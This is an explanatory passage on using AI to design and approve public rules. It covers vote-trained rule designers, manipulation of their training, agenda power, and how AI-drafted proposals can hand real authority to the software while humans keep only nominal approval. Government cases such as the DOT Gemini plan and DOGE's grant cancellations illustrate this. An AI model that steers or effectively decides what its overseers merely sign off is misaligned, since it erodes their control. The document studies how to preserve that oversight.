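The researchers in that study helped the designer by choosing a strong opponent for it. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed this help by starting from a random rule and having the designer compete against copies of itself.

In each cycle, groups of four people play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they liked better. The games differ only in how people happened to play, but researchers can still learn from the votes which kinds of outcome people like. They use the votes to update the imitation players, train a better rule and test it with new groups.

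After seven cycles with 1,656 people, at a cost of about $40,000, the designer arrived at much the same rule as before, including the harsh treatment of low contributions, with about a quarter as many human games. The rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. If people had no preference between the two, a result that good would occur by chance a little under 6 percent of the time, just missing the usual 5 percent standard. Tacchetti and colleagues, including Balaguer and Koster, later described the rule as more popular than strong policies conceived by humans, but it would be safer to say that it did at least as well as one such policy.

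The experiment also shows why a simulation needs regular updates. Imitation players trained on the early rules became steadily worse at predicting how people behaved under later ones. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox of the method, because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but can't fully train that model until people have lived under the rule.

Repeating the cycle helps, but it requires testing unfinished rules on people. That is harmless in a game with small sums, but a city could hardly assign its loading bays by a random rule for six months to see how firms react. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only situations where it is safe to experiment, and suggest limiting the range of rules in advance or starting with simulated data.

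### A shared pool that can run dry

A designer can be rewarded for something other than votes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that rewarded the designer for the total amount players took home. The researchers asked players afterwards what they thought of the result.

Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule sets how many units each player receives from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool cannot exceed 200, and the game ends if it reaches zero. The simplest rules fail. If everyone gets an equal share, players can keep everything and rely on others to refill the pool. If shares are proportional to what each player returned last time, anyone who returns nothing in one round gets nothing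 in any later round.

In the first test, 640 people played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% |
| AI's rule | 65% | 36% |

The AI's rule also produced by far the largest total for the players, about 150 percent more than the proportional rule by the researchers' estimate. It shared that total more equally than the proportional rule did. It was strict when the pool was low and generous when the pool was full. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a good offer to bring them back.

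This time the designer had a memory, which made its rule hard to explain. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a short formula that does something similar:

share of player i = w × (R / 4) + (1 − w) × R × (cᵢ / total returned)

w = (R / 200)²²

R is the number of units in the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round. The weight w determines how equal the shares are. With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets 50 units. At 190 units, w is about 0.32, so a player who returned nothing gets about 15. At 180 units, that player gets about 4, and at 100, almost nothing.

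In a second experiment, the formula earned players about as much as the AI's rule and divided the money more equally. The researchers then trained a new designer on all their data. In a test with 80 groups under each rule, the new designer's rule earned players more than the formula but again shared the money less equally. Players clearly preferred the formula. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again.

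That preference is hard to interpret, because the two groups received different information. The researchers explained how the formula worked, but told players under the AI's rule only that the manager of the pool aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. People may have liked the formula for its results or because they knew what to expect. Either way, the experiment supports using the AI system to discover a good policy and then adopting a simpler version.

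The choice of reward also matters. Players earned the most money under one designer but wanted to keep another, so an official who measured only earnings would have picked the less popular rule.

### Minorities in a majority vote

A rule can win a vote and still treat the losing side unfairly. In the investment game, tail players outnumber the head player by three to one, and training rewarded the designer for the total number of votes, so it could gain by giving up the head player's vote if that won more votes from the other three. Koster and colleagues concede that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the outnumbered player is the rich one, as the rich are in most real societies. They suggest adding protections to the designer's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

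The game also gives its minority a protection that many minorities lack, since head players can stop contributing and leave everyone worse off. The rule that ignored them failed for this reason.

In the permit sale, suppose a vote-seeking proposer keeps the plain rule but adds an annual levy of 6 on the firm with the highest values and splits it equally among the other three. That firm gains 11 a year under the plain rule, so it would still gain 5 and would keep bidding. Each of the other firms would gain an extra 2. The proposal would win by three votes to one and would also pass the test of voluntary participation. Only a constraint in the design brief, such as a ban on charges that apply to a named firm, would exclude it.

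Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully, selecting representatives by lot or using better voting rules. Their more basic criticism is that training an AI system on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Players in the investment game could not discuss the rules, propose an amendment or persuade anyone. They could only pick one of two options that somebody else had chosen, which gives the proposer power (see "Reviewing a proposal and deciding whether to approve it").

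### Short games and small sums

An experiment with ten rounds and stakes of a few pounds is weak evidence of how people would react to a tax or a permit system. People who receive their coins by chance may accept redistribution more readily than people who believe they earned their money. Participants also have little reason to look for loopholes that would take weeks to find and save them only pennies.

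In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues had new groups play three games in a row, each with an unpredictable end. Players' earnings grew from the first game to the third under the AI's rule. They fell under proportional shares, even though players in those groups had read an explanation of their rule. The AI's rule therefore worked better as players gained experience, at least over an hour or less. The stakes remained small, and all the players came from Britain and the United States. The researchers collected no finer demographic data, so nobody can tell whether the rule worked better for some groups than for others.

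Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither the finished rule nor the training process is guaranteed to resist manipulation. Someone who knows that their games will train the designer could play or vote in ways that steer it. A large delivery firm might accept losing money in a city's trial if that led to a rule worth more to it for years afterwards. A rule that people have voted for therefore still needs the searches described under "Finding unintended incentives".

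### Voting without understanding

Players in the investment game voted between two rules based on their experience of them. They then answered seven questions comparing the rules. Koster and colleagues found that players' answers about which rule would be better for them personally predicted their votes far more strongly than their other answers did. Answers about fairness and cooperation also predicted votes, so self-interest did not fully explain how players voted.

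One of the seven questions asked which rule was more transparent or predictable. Players tended to choose the AI's rule over strict equality, even though dividing a fund into four equal parts is simpler. Perhaps they meant that they could anticipate how the AI's rule would respond to their contributions, whereas under equality their payout depended mostly on other people. Players' feeling that a rule is transparent can't replace a comprehension test like the one in the previous section.

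People may misjudge a written rule but learn quickly from experiencing its results, and a vote after a trial reflects effects that no explanation would have included. However, a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have behaved differently if someone had explained the rules in words. They also accept that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which referees were human.

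### A designer rewarded only for votes

A designer rewarded for winning votes has no incentive to account for anything voters don't notice, so it will ignore costs that fall on outsiders or arrive after the vote. The imitation voters narrowed the reward further, because their formula used only each player's own relative payout. Fairness could win a simulated vote only by changing someone's payout, so the designer could not have learned to value fairness for its own sake.

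The researchers mainly reply that they never meant the AI system to make the final decision. They describe Democratic AI as a research method for finding promising rules and reject the idea of "AI government". In the supplement to the earlier version, Koster and colleagues list the points at which people keep control. People choose the rival rules, study the finished design with standard measures of productivity and equality, and decide whether it is safe, workable and fair enough to use. The reply is convincing as long as people take those later reviews seriously. If officials treat the vote as proof that a rule is good, they adopt the designer's narrow objective.

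### A trial of the permit sale

The city has only four firms, too few for an experiment, so it could recruit people to play them. It would give each person one firm's values for the busy and quiet seasons and pay them according to their profit. Each group would try two candidate rules, in either order, for several simulated years and then vote.

The number of voters needed depends on how close the vote is likely to be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the city would need about 80 independent voters if the true split is 66 to 34, but almost 1,000 if it is 54.5 to 45.5. Votes from the same group are not independent, because one selfish player can spoil a game for everyone, so the city would need more voters than this. If a small trial ends in a close vote, the city still won't know which rule people prefer.

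The overall vote share can also be misleading. Suppose people choose between the plain rule and the set-aside for small firms, and vote only on their own profit. Both large firms gain more under the plain rule, one small firm gains more under the set-aside, and the other small firm wins nothing either way. If that last player votes at random, the plain rule gets 62.5 percent on average. In a city with two large firms and ten small ones, the same preferences might produce the opposite result. The city should therefore report the votes for each role separately and ask people who voted against a rule what they disliked about it.

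The trial also needs players to represent people who never bid, such as residents. These players could receive a share of the city's revenue and perhaps lose money whenever a bay stands empty. Similarly, a trial of Boston's school start times would have needed the families who later protested against them. The real firms should also play a few rounds, because they have local knowledge that recruits lack. They might notice, for example, that the permits start after their delivery contracts have been signed.

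## Reviewing a proposal and deciding whether to approve it

After the trial, the transport office takes one rule to the city council, which usually votes to accept or reject it. The right to reject the rule protects the council less than it seems to, because the office chooses which rule the council votes on.

### How much a veto is worth

Suppose the city is also considering a daily toll for delivery vans. The council wants a toll of 4, while the transport office wants 10. The office makes a single proposal, and if the council rejects it, vans pay nothing. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of vote in 1978, in the context of local public spending.

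In their model, the council accepts any toll at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is. The council's ideal toll is 4 and the status quo is no toll, so the council accepts anything up to 8, and the office proposes 8. That leaves the council no better off than it would be without a toll.

If a no vote would leave an existing toll of 3 in place, the council accepts only tolls from 3 to 5, and the office proposes 5. When the status quo, q, is no higher than the council's ideal, a, the limit is:

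highest acceptable toll = 2a − q

| Toll if the council votes no | Tolls the council accepts | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | Proposes 8 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | Proposes 5 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | Proposes nothing |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | Proposes 10 |

With a status quo of 7, the council would like a lower toll but can't get one, because the office prefers 7 to anything else the council would accept and so never brings the matter to a vote.

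In the model, the office knows exactly what the council will accept. If it were unsure, it would ask for less than 8 to avoid losing the vote. The council also has more leverage if it can reject one proposal and expect a better one soon.

A proposer gains by making rejection look worse than it is. If the existing toll is 3 but the office persuades the council that a no vote would abolish it, the office can get a toll of 8 approved instead of 5. Someone other than the proposer should therefore tell the council what would happen if it voted no.

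Officials can also arrange a review so that silence counts as consent. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, offered to the US housing department. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each housing regulation. Agency staff would make the final decision, but under their instructions the proposed deletions were "the default case", and anyone who disagreed was supposed to write down a reason. Staff therefore had to do extra work to keep rules that were already law. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they don't show whether the department changed any rules because of the tool.

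### Giving power back to the approver

If the council can amend the proposal, it can change the toll from 8 to 4. The office would still bring the proposal forward when the status quo is 0, because it prefers a toll of 4 to none.

A toll is easy to amend because it is a single number, but amending an auction can break it. Suppose a council member adds a friendly-sounding clause to the highest-losing-bid rule, saying that no winner pays more than half its own bid. At honest bids of 10, 6, 5 and 3, the two winners pay 5 and 3. But the firm that values a permit at 10 could bid 5.2, still win, and pay only 2.6. The firm that values one at 5 could bid 6.5, displace the firm that bid 6, and pay 3.25. The rule is no longer strategy-proof, so every amendment has to go back to the checker before the final vote.

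Rival proposals give the council a choice without requiring it to draft anything. Suppose an association of delivery firms wants a toll of 1 and may make its own proposal. The council prefers 1 to the office's 8 because 1 is closer to its ideal of 4. To win, the office has to offer less than 7, and the association then has to raise its own offer. The competition pushes both offers towards 4.

This works because the rivals have different aims. If the transport office instead runs its AI system twice under the same brief and submits both results, the council gets two options that serve the same aim.

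The city can also improve the status quo by deciding in advance that last season's permit rules will continue if the council rejects new ones. A no vote then wouldn't close the bays, but members who like the old rules would find it easier to block better ones.

### Formal and real authority

The council in the toll example fully understands the proposal, but with a complicated rule it may have to rely on the proposer to explain what it is voting on. In 1997, economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over a decision that comes from having the information.

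In their model, a superior overrules a subordinate only after learning enough to have a preferred option. Otherwise the superior accepts the subordinate's recommendation, provided it is better than doing nothing. If E is the chance that the superior is informed and e is the chance that the subordinate is, then:

chance that the subordinate has real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the council studies three of every ten proposals closely enough to form its own view, and the proposer always has a recommendation. The council votes on all ten, but the proposer in effect decides the other seven. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and an AI system that drafts quickly can create both.

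They also saw a benefit in this, because subordinates put more effort into finding good ideas when they expect their superiors to adopt them. That argument is weaker for software, which needs no encouragement, but it still applies to the people who run the software.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to companies that use commercial AI models. A model that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Some of that authority lies with the vendor, which trains the model to favour certain values before any customer uses it.

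To measure this, Park gave language models 20 business scenarios with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation changed. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that instils values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave good reason to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed which groups' interests the model ranked first.

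These were management decisions, so the results may not carry over to a search that scores rules against a written formula. A city can still run a similar test by giving the AI system one brief that puts revenue first and another that puts small firms first. If both briefs produce much the same rule, the city should try a different vendor's model before concluding that no other rule is worth considering.

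### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

A council could try to recover real authority by reviewing proposals more carefully, but two biases make this harder. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

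| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Time per question | About 7 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| How people checked the answer | Questioned the AI system | Searched the web |
| Correct answers, AI system alone | 75% | 75% |
| Correct answers, people with the AI system | 71% | 73% or 74%, depending on the group |

People did no better in either experiment than they would have by accepting every answer. In the first, they ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the system had got wrong at first. But judging by the overall score, they also failed to accept about 100 of its 576 right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the system had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the correction owed little to people's scrutiny. In 40 others, people caught the system contradicting itself or worked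 out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

In the second experiment, half the participants also received a list of points to research, which the AI system had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73 percent and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Participants did about 1,700 hours of research if everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes on each question, but they scored no better than they would have by trusting the system.

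In the first experiment, reading AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the system seemed to help. The half of participants who did this moved less towards the system's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, against 69 percent for the others, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had also not planned the comparison on questions the system got wrong, so it needs repeating. A council could still easily adopt the idea by having a second team write the best case against each proposal. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

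Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did best together where people alone outperformed the AI.

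This suggests that city officials should concentrate on what they know and the proposer doesn't, such as which delivery firms share an owner. They add less by checking the proposer's arithmetic, which software can do.

The experiments are limited because they used AI systems from 2023, participants who were not experts, and only questions with one right answer. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, so trusting them is safer on average, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

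### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers often respond to unreliable AI systems by requiring a person to oversee them. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong party, because the supplier controls the system's design but psychological research suggests that automation bias also depends on the reviewer and the reviewer's organisation. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and that is often unknown.

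Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

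Requiring human review can achieve little by itself, as the US Congress shows. Its rules let staff draft bills with AI but reserve the final review for people. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* cites a Washington Post report that most staffers interviewed didn't know the rules on AI. The summary of one proposed amendment to a defence bill still contained the words "Claude responded" in its first line.

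A defender of human approval can reply that a council adopts a permit rule once and can take months to decide, whereas an official who uses an algorithm for individual cases may have only minutes for each. The council can also rely on proofs, searches and trials, so it doesn't have to judge the proposal by how convincing it sounds. This reply seems right for a city that considers one or two rules a year, but it gets weaker as the number of proposals grows.

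### When proposals multiply

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are flawed, and catches 60 percent of the flawed ones, so 20 pass. An AI system then raises the number of proposals to 10,000, with the same share of flaws. The reviewer works the same hours, so has a tenth of the time for each proposal, and catches only 20 percent of the flawed ones. Of the 500 flawed proposals, 400 now pass.

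flawed proposals that pass = N × f × (1 − c)

N is the number of proposals, f is the share with flaws and c is the share of flaws that the reviewer catches. If c had stayed at 60 percent, 200 flawed proposals would have passed, a tenfold increase caused by the tenfold rise in volume. The reviewer's loss of attention, which lowers c to 20 percent, doubles that number to 400. The size of this fall is an assumption, but its direction is plausible because a heavier mental load makes automation bias worse, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Recchia and colleagues cite.

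More proposals also mean more sound ones. If the reviewer approves every sound proposal, the number of sound rules rises from 950 to 9,500. The city gains 8,550 sound rules and 380 flawed ones, so the extra proposals are worthwhile if a flawed rule does less than about 22 times as much harm as a sound rule does good. That might be true of rules about parking hours, but probably not of rules about gas pipeline safety.

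In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that reviewers' capacity should limit how much AI-written text an agency uses. Agencies should also avoid AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking an AI system's claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision means doing the research again.

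Automated checks can reduce the reviewer's load. If software stops 90 percent of the 500 flawed proposals before the reviewer sees them, 50 remain. A reviewer who catches 20 percent of those lets through 40, compared with 400 without the checks. The remaining flaws will mostly be ones software can't test for, such as a false assumption about who owns a firm, so the reviewer should look for those first.

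Resubmission undermines even a careful review. If a reviewer misses a particular flaw 40 percent of the time and judges each version afresh, a proposer who submits five slightly different versions with that flaw has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through. Reviewers therefore need to see a proposal's earlier rejections.

As with planted loopholes, an agency can estimate c by mixing known bad proposals in with the real ones. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 percent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent.

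### The US Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's language model Gemini to draft federal regulations. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. According to people who were there, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. He typed in a topic someone in the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the part that would go into the federal code.

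At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

Several employees objected that writing regulations requires knowledge of the subject, existing law and court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One feared that staff would be left to proofread what the AI produced. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

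There is a reasonable case for using the technology more modestly. Federal rules can take years, and some of the researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought that AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. People also still have to approve every rule. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since 27 May, sets out the department's part of the process:

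1. The agency responsible for the subject asks to start work on a rule, and a departmental task force considers the request.
2. The agency's quality officer reviews the draft for plain language and technical soundness, and its lawyers check the legal basis.
3. Offices that report to the Secretary of Transportation, such as those for policy and budget, comment or agree within 7 days. The agency then has 14 days to resolve their comments.
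4. The Secretary approves or rejects the draft.
5. The White House budget office reviews it if the rule is significant, for example because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

The department then publishes the proposal and normally invites public comments. It has to respond to the significant ones before it issues a final rule, which people can challenge in court.

The third step takes 21 days if everyone uses the time allowed. That leaves 9 of Zerzan's 30 days for the request, the analysis, the drafting, the first reviews and the Secretary's approval. Producing a draft in 20 minutes shortens only one of these tasks, so officials who want to meet the target will be tempted to shorten the reviews. The same procedures require agencies to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each new significant regulation, which gives a smaller staff more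 to review.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the plan would let language models decide. That is formally wrong, because the Secretary still decides. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the models could gain real authority, even though the Secretary keeps formal authority, if reviewers had no time to form their own view. Writing a rule is also one of the ways officials form that view. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

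It is unclear how much the department has used the system. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, but it is not publicly known whether that rule went ahead. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Ankur Saini, a technology official at the department, says that some uses will have to run without people in the loop, because people will otherwise always be the limiting factor. He was talking about work such as the roughly 500,000 inspections of trucking companies each year, not about regulations. Still, Ascher takes the opposite view and wants people to be the limiting factor.

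Other governments are trying similar tools. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that the US Education Department is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use an AI product to find regulations to streamline, aiming to cut regulation by a third.

Legal doubts have also grown. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, July 2026) reported concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, August 2026) reported a warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

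*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE staffers pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. It later told a court that the exchange had only provided context for its decisions. In May 2026, the court rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, and it found the cancellations unconstitutional. The case concerned grants, not regulations, but officials who adopt an AI system's reasoning should expect courts to treat it as their own.

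### What to require before approval

The council can protect itself by refusing to vote until it has a complete approval file. Suppose the plain rule is in force, and the transport office proposes the set-aside, with one permit for the large firms and one for the small ones. The file should contain:

- *The brief.* The office should attach the prompts that it gave the AI system and a record of every change to the brief. Ascher recommends showing reviewers the prompts because language models tend to tell users what they want to hear.
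- *The rejected alternatives.* The office should list the best candidates it turned down, such as the reserve price of 6, and give its reasons. The list should include at least one proposal from someone with different aims, and an independent account of what happens if the council votes no.
- *The proofs and their assumptions.* The file should state each assumption in plain words and say who has confirmed it. Someone who signs off a formal proof may have confirmed only that two statements match (see "Checking that a rule has the properties claimed for it"). Under the set-aside, an important assumption is that the two large firms have different owners. A single owner could withdraw one bid and, without a minimum price, get the permit for nothing.
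- *The loopholes found.* The checker should report how it searched, what the office repaired and what remains open, such as a small firm leasing its permit to a large one.
- *The comprehension results.* The office should report scores separately for large firms, small firms and council members. If council members missed the planted error in the summary, they aren't ready to vote.
- *The gains and losses.* The table below shows these for the set-aside over a year, assuming honest bids.

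| | Plain rule | Set-aside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with the highest values | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Other large firm | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Small firm with the higher values | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Other small firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City revenue | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | −2 |

The set-aside costs the city and the large firms 5 in total and gives one small firm 3. A council may reasonably decide that this firm's access to the kerb is worth the difference, but it should know that the other small firm gains nothing. The table also leaves out anyone who doesn't bid. Residents who dislike early deliveries could still force the city to withdraw the rule, as families did with Boston's school timetable (see "Testing rules with the people who will live under them").

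Finally, the file should name the person who answers for the decision to recommend the rule. Green's criticism shows that a city only chooses whom to blame if it names a junior reviewer who has an hour per proposal and can't refuse. The file should name an official who decided to use the AI system, had time to read the file and had the power to stop the proposal. That official should explain the rule to the council without the proposer's help.

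If the file is incomplete, the council can postpone the vote and keep the plain rule for another sale. If it does this in the busy season, the small firm loses the 2 it would have gained under the set-aside, and the city collects 1 more.

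## Changing the rules after approval

When the council approves a set of permit rules, it also decides how much those rules can change without another vote. It can approve a fixed rule, a schedule of future changes and their dates, or a procedure by which officials or software adjust prices within limits. The table shows how each option would apply to a minimum price in the permit sale.

| What the council approves | Example | What firms know in advance |
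|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The minimum price is 2 | The minimum, until the next vote |
| Schedule | The minimum is 2 this year, 2.5 next year and 3 after that | Every value and its date |
| Procedure | Software moves the minimum by 0.5 after each sale, but never below 1 or above 3 | The range and the size of each step |

### New York's schedule

New York has charged most vehicles about $9 to enter Manhattan south of Central Park since 5 January 2025. AP's *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul paused a planned $15 toll in 2024, then reinstated it at $9 after that year's election. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority collects the toll and spends it on public transport. In November 2024, its board adopted a schedule that raises the toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

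A schedule suits a toll meant mainly to raise money, because the MTA can plan years of construction around known prices. But the increases don't depend on results. Unless somebody changes the schedule, the toll will rise in 2028 even if traffic has already fallen as far as anyone wants.

The toll also led to a dispute over whether an approver can withdraw its approval. The federal transport department approved the toll in 2024 and, under a new president, withdrew its approval in February 2025. In March 2026, Judge Lewis Liman ruled the withdrawal unlawful. He held that the department could end the programme only on the terms of its agreement with the MTA, which left that decision to New York, according to *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can’t Kill Congestion Pricing* (2026) in Streetsblog, an outlet that supports the toll. The department appealed, claiming that changed priorities entitle it to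 reconsider. In late November 2026 the appeal was still pending and the toll was still running, Streetsblog's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) reports. A city can avoid such a dispute by writing into the approval who may end the rule, on what grounds and with how much notice.

### Singapore's quarterly reviews

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) charges drivers by place and time of day, and reviews the charges every quarter against a target speed range. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) gives the range as 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on other main roads. In its 2026 reviews, LTA raised charges in steps of one Singapore dollar where traffic speeds stayed below the range.

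In the latest review, on 16 November 2026, LTA announced that it would raise the charge on one expressway stretch from S$4 to S$5 between 8.30 and 9 a.m. and introduce a S$1 charge on another in the late afternoon. The Straits Times' *ERP rates at PIE, CTE stretches to rise by $1* (2026) adds that both changes start on 4 January 2027, after a S$1 holiday discount at 12 locations. It also reports that LTA named two more places where it will start charging if congestion persists.

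The method is predictable but can be slow. LTA had not charged drivers in the Orchard shopping district since April 2020. Speeds there fell below the target range in October 2025. LTA published a warning in March 2026 and, according to its *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* (2026), brought back a weekday charge of S$1 that September. The warning gave drivers months to prepare, but traffic in the district was slow for about eleven months before the charge returned.

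LTA also keeps to one objective. A member of parliament asked whether the government would review the timing of the March increases, given higher petrol prices. Siow (2026), the acting transport minister, replied in *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* that the charge exists to manage congestion.

### Virginia's moving toll

The toll on the I-66 express lanes near Washington changes every six minutes, too often for anyone to vote on each price. In December 2015, Virginia's Commonwealth Transportation Board authorised tolls inside the Beltway, the capital's ring road, at whatever rates federal law made necessary. In practice, the toll rises with traffic to keep the average speed at 45 mph or more, and the formula had no upper limit.

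The lanes opened on 4 December 2017. The toll for the ten-mile trip rose from $4.50 at 5:36 a.m. to $34.50 at 8:36, according to *I-66 express lanes debut with $34.50 toll, among highest in US* (Lazo, 2017). Drivers called it highway robbery, and a newly elected state legislator promised to push for a cap. *New I-66 tolls reach $40, but VDOT stands behind them* (Equipment World, 2017) reports that the peak reached $40 the next day, then fell to $23 and then $25.50.

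Critics said officials had promised peaks of $7 in the morning and $9 in the afternoon. Officials replied that those figures were for the average trip. Their forecasts of the average held up well. The average round trip on the first day cost $14.50, against the $17 estimated in 2015, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *VDOT reports average toll on I-66 was $14.50 after 4 days* (2017). But nobody had prepared the public for the highest price. An approver should therefore ask for the whole range of likely prices and the number of people who would pay the highest ones.

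According to *Transform66* (Donohue, 2019), a first-year review by Virginia's deputy transport secretary, only 0.13 percent of toll payers, or about 24 people a day, paid more than $40. The average round trip cost $12.59. Average speeds rose from 46.8 to 52.5 mph in the morning and from 46.4 to 55.3 mph in the afternoon. The state also began testing changes to the tolling system. The changes lowered tolls, but they had the smallest effect between 8 and 9 a.m., when drivers most wanted relief.

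High prices still draw complaints. In October 2026, Potomac Local News published *Woman says I-66 express lanes cost her more than $100 round trip*. By then the express lanes also covered 22.5 miles outside the Beltway, so a long trip could include two tolled sections. A cap would make such bills less likely, but the council would have to accept slower traffic once the toll reached the cap.

A procedure is riskier when it has few participants, because each can influence it far more than one driver can influence the toll on I-66. Suppose the software sets a minimum price for quiet-season permit sales, raising it by 0.5 when both permits sell and lowering it by 0.5 when one doesn't. The minimum stands at 2.5, and the four firms value a permit at 8, 3, 2 and 1. If the second firm buys at 2.5, it gains 0.5, but the minimum rises to 3 and it gains nothing in the next quiet season. If it stays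 out, it gains nothing now, but the minimum falls to 2 and it gains 1 next time. The city could prevent this by tying the minimum to something the firms don't control, such as inflation.

### Trying the new rules in one place first

A council that doubts a forecast can approve a trial instead of a permanent rule. Suppose the city sells loading permits on 20 streets. It could introduce the set-aside on ten of them, chosen by lot, and keep the plain rule on the other ten as a comparison group. The estimated effect is then:

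effect = (trial after − trial before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If the average wait for a bay falls from 12 minutes to 9 on the trial streets and from 12 to 10 on the others, the set-aside accounts for only one minute of the three-minute drop on the trial streets.

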